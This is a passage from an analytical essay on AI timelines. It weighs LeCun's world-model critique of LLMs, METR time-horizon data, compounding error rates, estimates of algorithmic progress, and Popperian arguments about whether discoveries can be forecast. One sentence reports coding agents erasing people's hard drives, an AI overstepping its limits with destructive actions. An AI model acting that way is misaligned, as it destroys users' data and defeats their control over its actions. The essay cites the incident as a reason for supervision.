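which is the gap between the predicted summary of the next observation and the real one. There is a useless way to make this gap zero, which is for the encoder to produce the same numbers whatever it sees, so designers need some further device to keep the summaries informative. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal.

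The approach has produced some results. 鉅亨網 singles out LeWorldModel, a system from March 2026 with only 15 million parameters, which learned directly from pixels. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time at Push-T, a standard task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, and planned up to about 50 times faster than existing methods. That is promising, but pushing a block on a flat surface is much simpler than working in a kitchen.

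LeCun's claim about LLMs is harder to assess. He says that when an LLM describes the consequences of an action, it is reproducing patterns from its training text without simulating anything. One of his examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Many LLMs recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too. Avoiding this mistake takes hardly any physics, though, and it resembles the mistakes that most models made on the altered riddles. GPT-6 Astra did simulate a maze game, but that was a small world with fixed rules.

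Researchers who think text isn't enough disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants systems to learn largely from video and other sensory data. The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI argues that passively watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act, because the agent learns which things go together but can't experiment to find out what causes what. The chapter is more hopeful than the survey result would suggest. It finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to human-level performance in the physical world, and says the field may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

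The shortfall has narrowed only a little in the physical world. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's video generator, Veo, can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene. He took this to mean that it has some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave, but conceded that its physics isn't completely accurate. LeCun said in October 2026 that still no robot matched a ten-year-old.

Most skilled mental work doesn't involve handling objects, however, and LeCun makes large exceptions for it. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. According to 鉅亨網, he would keep LLMs as one layer of a future system, where they would handle language and work directly on code, mathematics and documents. Even if his argument is correct about robots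 and human-level intelligence, LLMs could still do much of the work of engineers and lawyers.

His partial answer is that a system acting in the digital world must also predict what its actions will do. Coding agents have erased people's hard drives. Such failures are a serious reason not to let these systems work unsupervised, but the problem is easier to handle on a computer than in a kitchen, because an agent can often try an action on a copy first.

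LeCun also predicts timing, unlike people who accept premise 5. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun* reports that he predicted at a symposium in Seoul in October 2025 that LLMs would be obsolete within five years. He has a financial interest in being right. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he has raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs and gave no definite date for its first world model.

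### Long-range planning

Long-range planning means choosing actions now to reach a distant goal, dividing the work into stages and revising the plan as things change. Hassabis gave Kantrowitz the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. He said that current systems can make short-term plans but not long-range ones.

Reinforcement learning is difficult to use on long tasks because a model has to finish a task to get its reward. A model practising on year-long projects waits a year for its first reward, compared with an hour for hour-long tasks. Running thousands of copies in parallel produces more rewards but doesn't make the first one arrive sooner. A good world model would help because a system could simulate the year, which is one reason Hassabis considers such models essential.

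The usual workaround is to plan in writing. The model drafts a plan, carries out the first part, looks at the result and revises the rest, and the harness stores the current version. LeCun objects that a model doing this picks the plan that reads best, without predicting how the world would change. The objection has less force when feedback comes quickly. A programmer's tests reveal a mistake within seconds, so the model can use the results to improve even a mediocre plan.

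The best measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at a success rate of 50 per cent. By May 2026 the strongest models were so close to the limits of the test that METR warned against relying on any figure above 16 hours.

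These figures do reflect planning to some extent, because METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, but finding a fault in a complex system counts as a long one, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can score, and the people who set the human times lacked the background knowledge of a regular employee. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. So in well-specified software work, the length of task at which AI planning falls short has risen from hours to days. A result of sixteen hours, or two working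 days, is still weak evidence of whether AI can follow a plan that runs for years, though.

### Reliability

Small errors add up over any long task, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a system gets 99 steps out of 100 right, its errors are independent and it never corrects one, its chance of getting through 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

LeCun used reasoning of this kind in 2023 to argue that LLMs can't be relied on for long answers.

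Even imperfect checking greatly raises the chance of success. If the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance of success rises to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent. If it catches 99 errors in 100, the chance is about 99 per cent. Compounding errors are therefore a problem mainly for systems that can't detect their own mistakes.

Taking a majority vote among several attempts is one way to notice errors. If three independent attempts at each step are each right 99 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.97 per cent of the time, and a task of 100 steps succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. But voting makes things worse on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time and there are only two possible answers, a vote of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a vote of 101 about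 2 per cent. *LEAD* (2026) identifies such steps as a bottleneck in long puzzles. Splitting a long task into small parts makes models more reliable, but a model that consistently gets one step wrong will still fail the task.

The arithmetic also has an encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for the number of steps $H$ that a system with accuracy $p$ per step can complete with probability $s$:

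$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, while at 99.9 per cent accuracy it has the same chance of completing one of 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single questions, therefore lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

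The team then tested whether models behave like this. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake.

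The model's accuracy fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate couldn't fully explain its mistakes. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the record of the model's earlier answers, and the model went on to make more errors. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models completed more steps but were no less prone to this effect.

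Reasoning models were largely free of it and could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100, which corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps if errors are independent. For simple operations, the shortfall had narrowed greatly by autumn 2025.

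On realistic tasks, METR still finds a large gap between the length of task a model can complete half the time (its 50 per cent horizon) and the length it can complete 80 per cent of the time. When METR first measured GPT-5, its 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only about 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, measured later in 2025 on the same tasks, had double the 50 per cent horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. Both estimates for Opus were very uncertain, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer run.

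If the chance of error per minute were constant, the 50 per cent horizon would be only about three times as long as the 80 per cent one, since $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8 \approx 3.1$. The real gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times, and if success were a coin toss, all six runs would have the same result on only one task in 32. Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were therefore not random, and trying again would not have helped much.

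An employer can depend on a model for tasks at which it always succeeds, provided somebody can tell in advance which they are. But many jobs need a success rate well above 80 per cent. METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99 per cent success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend, but the horizon starts much lower, so models would still take a long time to reach 99 per cent success on long tasks.

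### One or two breakthroughs, or none

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", probably in continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, or better long-term reasoning and planning. He said it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but that, if pushed, he would side with those who expect breakthrough innovations. He was sure that large models of the present kind would be a key component of AGI, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

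Khoja and Hiscott think that most of the remaining progress needs only ordinary research and engineering. Workarounds such as context, notes and written plans support this view, because they have made up for much of what the models lack without requiring a new kind of network. Their position is weakest on continual learning, where the workarounds don't address the original problem, and on tasks at which a model fails every time.

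Part of this disagreement is about how to count cases like the experiment with running totals. Making the models bigger did not stop them from repeating their own mistakes, as premise 3 implies, but reinforcement learning on written reasoning largely stopped it. Anyone who said in 2023 that scale alone would never fix the problem may well have been right, but this fix was in use within about two years.

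## What counts as a breakthrough and how much they have mattered

The fix for models that repeat their own mistakes may be one of the breakthroughs that AI needs according to premise 4, or it may be evidence that the field can manage without them, depending on how breakthroughs are distinguished from ordinary improvements. By a simple test, a new idea is an ordinary improvement if people could have got the same result with the older method at a cost that somebody would have paid.

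### Putting a price on an idea

Researchers often measure the value of an idea by how much computation it saves. An idea has a compute-equivalent gain of $g$ if developers could reach the same performance without it by using $g$ times as much computation.

They could also wait until they can afford it. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the computation used to train notable AI systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, mainly because companies bought more chips. The computation that a dollar buys grew only 1.35-fold a year. The older method therefore makes up for a gain of $g$ after about

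$$t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln 4}\ \text{years if spending keeps rising}, \qquad t = \frac{\ln g}{\ln 1.35}\ \text{years if it stays flat.}$$

A tenfold gain is equivalent to 1.7 years of rising budgets, or nearly eight years on a fixed budget. The same idea can therefore be a breakthrough for a university with a fixed budget but only a convenience for a rich company whose budget is rising.

Some savings in computing power are clearly ordinary. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1. The saving came from several technical improvements, including a more efficient form of attention. But Meta had enough computing power to train its model without them, so a saving of this size isn't a breakthrough under the test.

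### The transformer and human feedback

Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest standard at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher standard.

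The gap between transformers and LSTMs widens because a transformer gains more from each increase in computation. The team extended the two curves and estimated a gain of about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. A 352-fold gain equals about four years of growth in computing budgets, and the real delay would have been longer because the gap would have kept widening during those years.

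Counting computation also leaves out how easily training can be sped up with more chips. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time, so adding chips speeds up its training much less than a transformer's. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) suggest that the transformer may have mattered partly because it gave developers a convenient way to use large amounts of computation.

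The transformer therefore passes the test by a fairly wide margin, because nobody in 2017 could have paid for an LSTM as good as the LLMs of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues warn, though, that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Training on human feedback, which made chatbots practical in 2022, is a weaker example of a breakthrough. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the LLM to produce answers the second network scores highly. Before this, users had to write careful prompts and examples to get good answers from a model. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, argues that human feedback counts as an efficiency gain, because a much smaller model trained with it can perform as well as a larger one trained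 without it.

On that view, human feedback was an ordinary improvement, but it had enormous commercial effects. It gave people who had never learned to write a prompt access to abilities the models already had. Premise 4 is about abilities that models lack, so human feedback is a poor example of the breakthroughs the field needs under that premise.

### Reasoning models can be classed either way

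Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on mathematics and science tests by as much as roughly ten times more training compute would have allowed. If that were their only benefit, they would have delivered these results less than two years before bigger compute budgets did.

Reasoning models used familiar techniques. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some earlier LLMs could add large numbers accurately when told to work step by step. It describes OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a new approach to scaling, in which a model uses more computation when answering instead of during training.

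But an average over many test questions can hide a difference in kind. The running-total task suggests one, since DeepSeek's reasoning model far outlasted the model it was built on. The same commenter who counts these methods as savings also says that they made advanced mathematics and programming possible, which had been "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nobody has trained a model of the older kind with a hundred or a thousand times the computation to see whether it could prove an open conjecture. Without that experiment, the test's result is clear for scores on a science quiz but only a guess for long proofs.

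A sceptic who counts reasoning models as a breakthrough can say that premise 3 was right and scaling alone was not enough. But this breakthrough came within two years of ChatGPT, from a company that was also selling products, so the need for another one is a weak reason to expect a long wait.

If the advances that took models from wrongly subtracting small kiwis from the total in a word problem to helping prove old conjectures count as ordinary improvement, then breakthroughs remain rare. But if ordinary improvement can do that much, it is much harder to say which of today's failures it cannot fix.

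It is defensible to count reasoning models either as a breakthrough or as an ordinary improvement, but the choice has to be consistent. A sceptic who calls them a breakthrough when explaining why scaling fell short also has to count them as one when estimating how often breakthroughs happen. Likewise, enthusiasts who count them as more scaling can't also cite them as proof that new ideas come quickly.

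### Large ideas, small ideas and computing power

Ho and colleagues made the best-known attempt to divide the credit for progress. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted them to a formula of this form:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token, $N$ is its number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text and $Y$ is the publication date. The other letters are constants. The two exponential terms represent better methods, since they lower the error for later models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

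The fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the improvement in methods from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to having about 22,000 times as much computation. The computation actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period. The team attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to scaling and 5 to 40 per cent to better methods.

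The transformer's estimated gain is a factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain from better methods, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. By this estimate, a steady flow of smaller ideas produced most of the rest.

But the formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) shows how this assumption can mislead. Suppose developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as the models get larger, the statistics will wrongly show a tenfold improvement in methods between 2018 and 2025.

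Gundlach and colleagues tested for this by replacing components of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most replacements raised it by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. When the team put back four old components at once, the transformer still improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

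Only two changes grew much more valuable with scale. One was the transformer itself. The other was a correction in 2022 to the way developers divided computation between larger models and more text, which was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. The remaining ideas together were worth 2.6. The product of the three factors is about 3,360, of which the transformer's share is

$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.72$$

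With the 2022 correction, the share rises to 88 per cent.

These shares depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than $10^{17}$ operations, so the team had to extend the curves about 100,000-fold to reach 2023. The result is sensitive to small changes in slope. Epoch AI reports that an earlier version of the paper estimated a total gain above 20,000 at $10^{23}$ operations, while the current version estimates 3,360 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$.

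The team may also have undervalued a smaller idea, mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network. They assigned these designs a fixed gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 at large scale that were still rising. Using a higher figure would reduce the transformer's share, but it would add another idea whose value depends on computing power.

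Neither study could properly separate the effect of better methods from that of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated them by combining a published model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of training text from each year. At the largest scale they tried, newer text gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. The comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it covers only progress made after that breakthrough. Most of the gain came from collecting and filtering web pages more carefully, which is an ordinary kind of improvement. Patel and Han caution that small models like theirs probably benefit more from clean text than large ones do, and that newer designs also helped keep very large training runs from breaking down.

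Byrnes gives an example of the scale of this ordinary progress. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. The individual factors are rough, but the total can be explained without a breakthrough as large as the transformer.

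The overall pace of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. An Epoch AI author guesses that the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. For abilities that another model has already reached, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a twentyfold fall each year, with a range of 2 to 200 times.

Researchers interpret this record in opposite ways. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on discovering fundamentally new architectures. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues say that efficiency gains came largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The experiments favour Gundlach's team on the core design of language models, but Patel and Han's results favour the DeepMind view on data.

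Language models improved greatly between 2018 and 2023 without a new architecture, because developers were still benefiting from the last one. So even if one idea accounts for most of the gain in efficiency, the next large gain in ability may not need another. Premise 4 needs evidence that the benefits of the existing architecture are running out before the models can do most skilled work, which a history of where past efficiency gains came from can't provide.

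### From an idea to its effects

Ideas whose value depends on scale can seem useless for years. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. If a model succeeds on one attempt in 10,000 and makes 16 attempts at each problem, it gets at least one reward on about 0.2 per cent of problems. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, the figure is 81 per cent. An Epoch AI author thinks that training with human feedback and training for reasoning would both plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2.

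Computing power can therefore help people discover ideas as well as use them. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody invented the transformer until 2026. With the computing power available by then, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. This weakens the link between premises 3 and 4, because scaling that fails to supply a missing ability may still make the idea behind it much easier to find.

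The *International AI Safety Report* says that conceptual breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict, and that integrating one could take many years after its discovery because existing hardware, infrastructure and conventions can hold back its use at scale.

The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". He argues that a company that wanted to bet on a new method could give it vast computing power at once.

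The arithmetic partly supports his argument. At fourfold growth a year, training computation rises about a thousandfold in five years, and a new method that ran well on existing chips could remove that wait. But researchers also developed training with human feedback and made the 2022 correction during those five years, and more chips alone would not have produced either. A sufficiently different method might also need different hardware.

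Alexander expects companies to stay with LLMs while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he thinks they will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have "lying around". That may work if the missing idea is among the proposals. Someone who accepts premise 4 in its strong form thinks nobody has had the idea yet, and that spare computing power shortens the wait for it only by making experiments easier.

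Reasoning models are the best evidence for a short delay. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a model close to it by January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is an October 2025 update to the safety report, issued because capabilities had changed so much since January. For example, AI systems could now work on their own for longer.

The two intervals measure different things, though. A competitor took four months to copy a finished product, while five years passed between a research paper and a commercial success. Researchers also took up the transformer quickly, and OpenAI had built GPT-2 on it by 2019. Reasoning training had the further advantage that developers could apply it to LLMs they already had, on the same chips. The safety report's "many years" remains plausible for an idea that requires starting again, but neither case supports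 Bouchard's near-certainty that a new approach would need more than seven years.

Byrnes, who objected to that claim, expects a much shorter delay. He doubts that LLMs will ever reach AGI and expects it to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. He thinks going from a version that looks irrelevant to one far beyond human ability would take zero to two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of research at most. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written. A system that had to work everything out for itself would not have that advantage, so its developers would already have solved most of the problem by the time it could do valuable work.

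He finds some support in the history of LLMs. By his estimate, improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, have been worth less than a factor of about 10. This suggests researchers soon get close to the best a method can do. The small gains in Gundlach's experiments fit this well.

But the transformer took years to become powerful because it needed far more computation and text. Byrnes replies that his brain-like AI would need very little computation and wouldn't depend on a stock of training data. If so, neither would delay it. These are predictions about a system nobody has built, however, and the precedents are different. Reasoning models had LLMs to build on, whereas Byrnes's system would start from nothing.

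The brain shows that learning from much less text is possible, but not how quickly engineers could improve a first working copy. Byrnes says that the comparison with LLMs isn't very strong evidence and that he has no experience training them. If he is right anyway, the decisive system will attract little attention until shortly before it overtakes people, and progress in LLMs will give almost no warning of it.

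## Whether the date of a discovery can be forecast

Byrnes expects little warning because of how he thinks the decisive system would learn. Premise 5 is the much more general claim that nobody can forecast when the missing idea will come, whatever it turns out to be. Some philosophers defend a claim of this kind as a matter of logic, while several writers on AI have calculated probabilities anyway.

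### The argument from logic

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against Marxists and others who believed they had found laws of historical development. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes its five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
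2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So people who look for such a theory have the wrong aim.

If "the automation of skilled mental work" replaces "the course of history", the first three steps become the argument from premises 4 and 5.

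The argument depends on step 2. Popper's reason for it is that if people could predict what they will know tomorrow, they would already know it today. He found this convincing in itself, but he also worked out a formal proof, which he published in 1982. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his description of the proof, which is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results.

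Popper thought some social prediction was possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Scientists mostly make conditional predictions. They can turn one into an unconditional prophecy only when they also know that the condition holds, as astronomers do when they predict an eclipse. On Popper's view, then, a forecaster can say that if somebody solves continual learning, machines will be able to do jobs that depend on years of memory, but not that somebody will solve it by 2035.

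The physicist David Deutsch takes the argument further in an interview, Walker's *Against Bayesianism*. He imagines somebody in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply power, so no forecast could have included nuclear energy. Even a forecaster who had somehow known about nuclear power would have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because nobody in 1900 could foresee the movement that later turned people against it.

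Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. By this standard, "we will solve this problem within X years" is a prophecy, and he told Walker that if he had ever written such a thing about ageing, it was a mistake. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. Deutsch accepts probabilities that an explanation supplies, such as those of collisions with asteroids from the asteroid belt.

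### Knowing what and knowing when

Popper's reason for step 2 concerns the content of a discovery. A complete description of a proof is a proof, so anyone who could completely describe next year's proof would already have it. But premise 5 is about dates, and people can estimate when a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. Tao suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis, and although the proof came far sooner, naming a year was not contradictory.

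Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds a fallacy in Popper's argument. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now. Nobody can have such knowledge now, but it doesn't follow that forecasts of what people will come to know must fail. The article compares Popper to a professor who warns a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The warning is true, but it doesn't show whether the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions people in the early twentieth century who foresaw television without knowing how to build a set.

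Some discoveries are easier to foresee than others. Pearson (2015) points out in *On the belated discovery of fission* that physicists predicted the neutrino and the Higgs boson long before anybody detected them, whereas nuclear fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, came as a complete surprise. For abilities that AI lacks, such as continual learning, researchers can state what a solution has to achieve and would recognise one, but they don't know how it will work. They can at least measure how far existing systems fall short, which nobody could do for fission before its discovery.

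*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a critical summary of one of his talks, points out that people can't predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than they do, but they can predict that it will beat them. The comparison with forecasting AGI is limited, because people are confident of the chess result after watching such programs win many games under the same rules, whereas no one has ever seen a field discover AGI.

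A defender of Popper can reply that the date of a discovery depends on its content. The time a problem takes depends on how hard it is, and often nobody knows how hard it was until somebody has solved it. This is true, and it is the best support for premise 5. An estimate should therefore cover a wide range of dates, but this doesn't make all dates equally likely or rule out the early ones.

Masrani defends Popper in another way, in reply to Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel had argued that predicting when advanced AI will arrive may be harder than predicting the climate, but that the two tasks don't differ in kind, because both can use laws and trends. Masrani answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop at any time. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because climate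 forecasts also depend on how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and new inventions could change that. Masrani accepts that people can extend a trend for a limited time and objects only to extending it arbitrarily far, so his objection applies much less to a forecast for 2030 than to one for the year 3000.

Deutsch's ban on probabilities is harder to keep to, and he seems to relax it himself. He told Walker that he admired *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which answered no, explained why the system could not last, and by his count was only five years off. The book made this dated forecast about a whole society, even though new knowledge could have changed that society's course. If explanations can support a rough date for the end of the Soviet Union, it is hard to see why they could never support one for a discovery.

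If the timing of discoveries cannot be forecast, sceptics cannot forecast it either. Masrani calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. If it is, so is Bouchard's low probability for the next five to ten years. People have also been badly wrong in predicting that nothing new was coming. Zender quotes the physicist Albert Michelson, who wrote in 1894, before quantum mechanics and relativity, that science had already discovered the more important fundamental laws of physics.

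### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Stuart Russell believes that breakthroughs are unpredictable, but he uses this to warn that they may come early. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about his book *Human Compatible*, he said AI was several breakthroughs short of human level but that breakthroughs "can happen overnight". His example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, said that extracting energy from atoms was impossible. On 12 September Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus split by a neutron releases more neutrons that split others. Russell concludes in the book that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", as quoted in Human Journey's *Human Compatible*.

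Rutherford's actual words were more careful. Badash (1986) quotes him as saying that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy with the means at hand and "with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". That was literally true, since nobody could have done it in 1933. Many sceptical claims about AI are likewise about what present methods can't do. Such a claim can be true without indicating how soon the methods will change.

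Szilard's idea did not make nuclear power possible overnight, either. As he put it, in words that the Nuclear Museum quotes, a chain reaction would work "if we could find an element which is split by neutrons" and emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Nobody knew of such an element, and finding one took more than five years:

- In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome began to bombard uranium with neutrons. According to the Nuclear Museum, scientists believed that the products were new, heavier elements.
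- On 21 December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin, by accident. Pearson blames the delay on a remarkable series of missteps, misfortunes and oversights.
- On 2 December 1942 the first chain reaction ran, as Adams (2013), in *Anniversary*, recounts. That was a little over nine years after Szilard had thought of it.

In this history, advances came both earlier and later than one might have expected. One idea came the day after a leading expert had dismissed the whole prospect. The discovery that made the idea usable came years later than it might have, although physicists were already doing the right experiment.

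Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which famously came to him at a kerb, may have been less sudden than it sounds. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* describes the concept as the product of a rich exchange of ideas between disciplines. Someone who had followed that exchange closely might have seen that such an idea was becoming more likely, but could hardly have predicted the day it would come.

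The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that in 1903 the New York Times suggested a machine that could really fly might take one million to ten million years, and that the Wright brothers flew about two months later. A dramatic case like this shows only that a short wait is possible. People remember such forecasts because they failed so badly, and forget the many times an expert called something impossible and nobody invented it soon afterward. To judge how likely a short wait is, we need some estimate of how often advances come.

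### An estimate from the calendar alone

Scott Alexander makes such an estimate in Astral Codex Ten using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random point in the interval between the last great advance and the next. Let $T$ be the number of years since the last advance and $R$ the number of years still to wait. The share of the interval that has already passed is

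$$u = \frac{T}{T+R}$$

If the present is a random point, $u$ is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than $t$ years exactly when $u$ is less than $T/(T+t)$, so

$$P(R > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years ago. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for an advance as large is $9/18$, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three is $9/12$, so there is a 25 per cent chance that one comes within three years. Alexander makes the same calculation for modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The median wait for an advance of that size is sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within about five.

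He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm of this size should still allow a 25 per cent chance that somebody develops it in the next three to five years. Many believers in LLMs expect AGI on about the same timescale.

The same formula also makes a long wait quite likely. With $T = 9$, there is a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81. The probability of longer waits falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite. So anyone who uses the formula to argue that the advance might come by 2029 also has to accept an equal chance that it will not have come by 2053.

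Deutsch would reject the calculation because it uses no explanation of how discoveries happen. Its only input is a date, so it would give the same answer for anything else that began nine years ago. This is a good reason to treat the result as a starting estimate that better evidence can easily overturn.

### A constant discovery rate

Another approach is to assume a constant discovery rate, $h$. This is the chance per year that somebody makes a discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If great advances arrive independently at this rate, the chance of exactly $k$ of them in $t$ years is

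$$P(N = k) = \frac{(ht)^k e^{-ht}}{k!}$$

With one advance every nine years on average, $h = 1/9$, and the expected number in three years is $1/3$. The chances of at least one advance and of at least two are then

$$1 - e^{-1/3} \approx 0.28, \qquad 1 - e^{-1/3}\left(1 + \tfrac13\right) \approx 0.045$$

The chance of one advance is close to Alexander's 25 per cent, but the chance of two is only 4.5 per cent.

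If research speeds up and the rate doubles, the chance of at least one advance within three years rises to 49 per cent, and the chance of at least two rises to 14 per cent. At least one advance becomes 1.7 times as likely and at least two become more than three times as likely, so faster research changes the forecast proportionally more for people who think that several ideas are missing.

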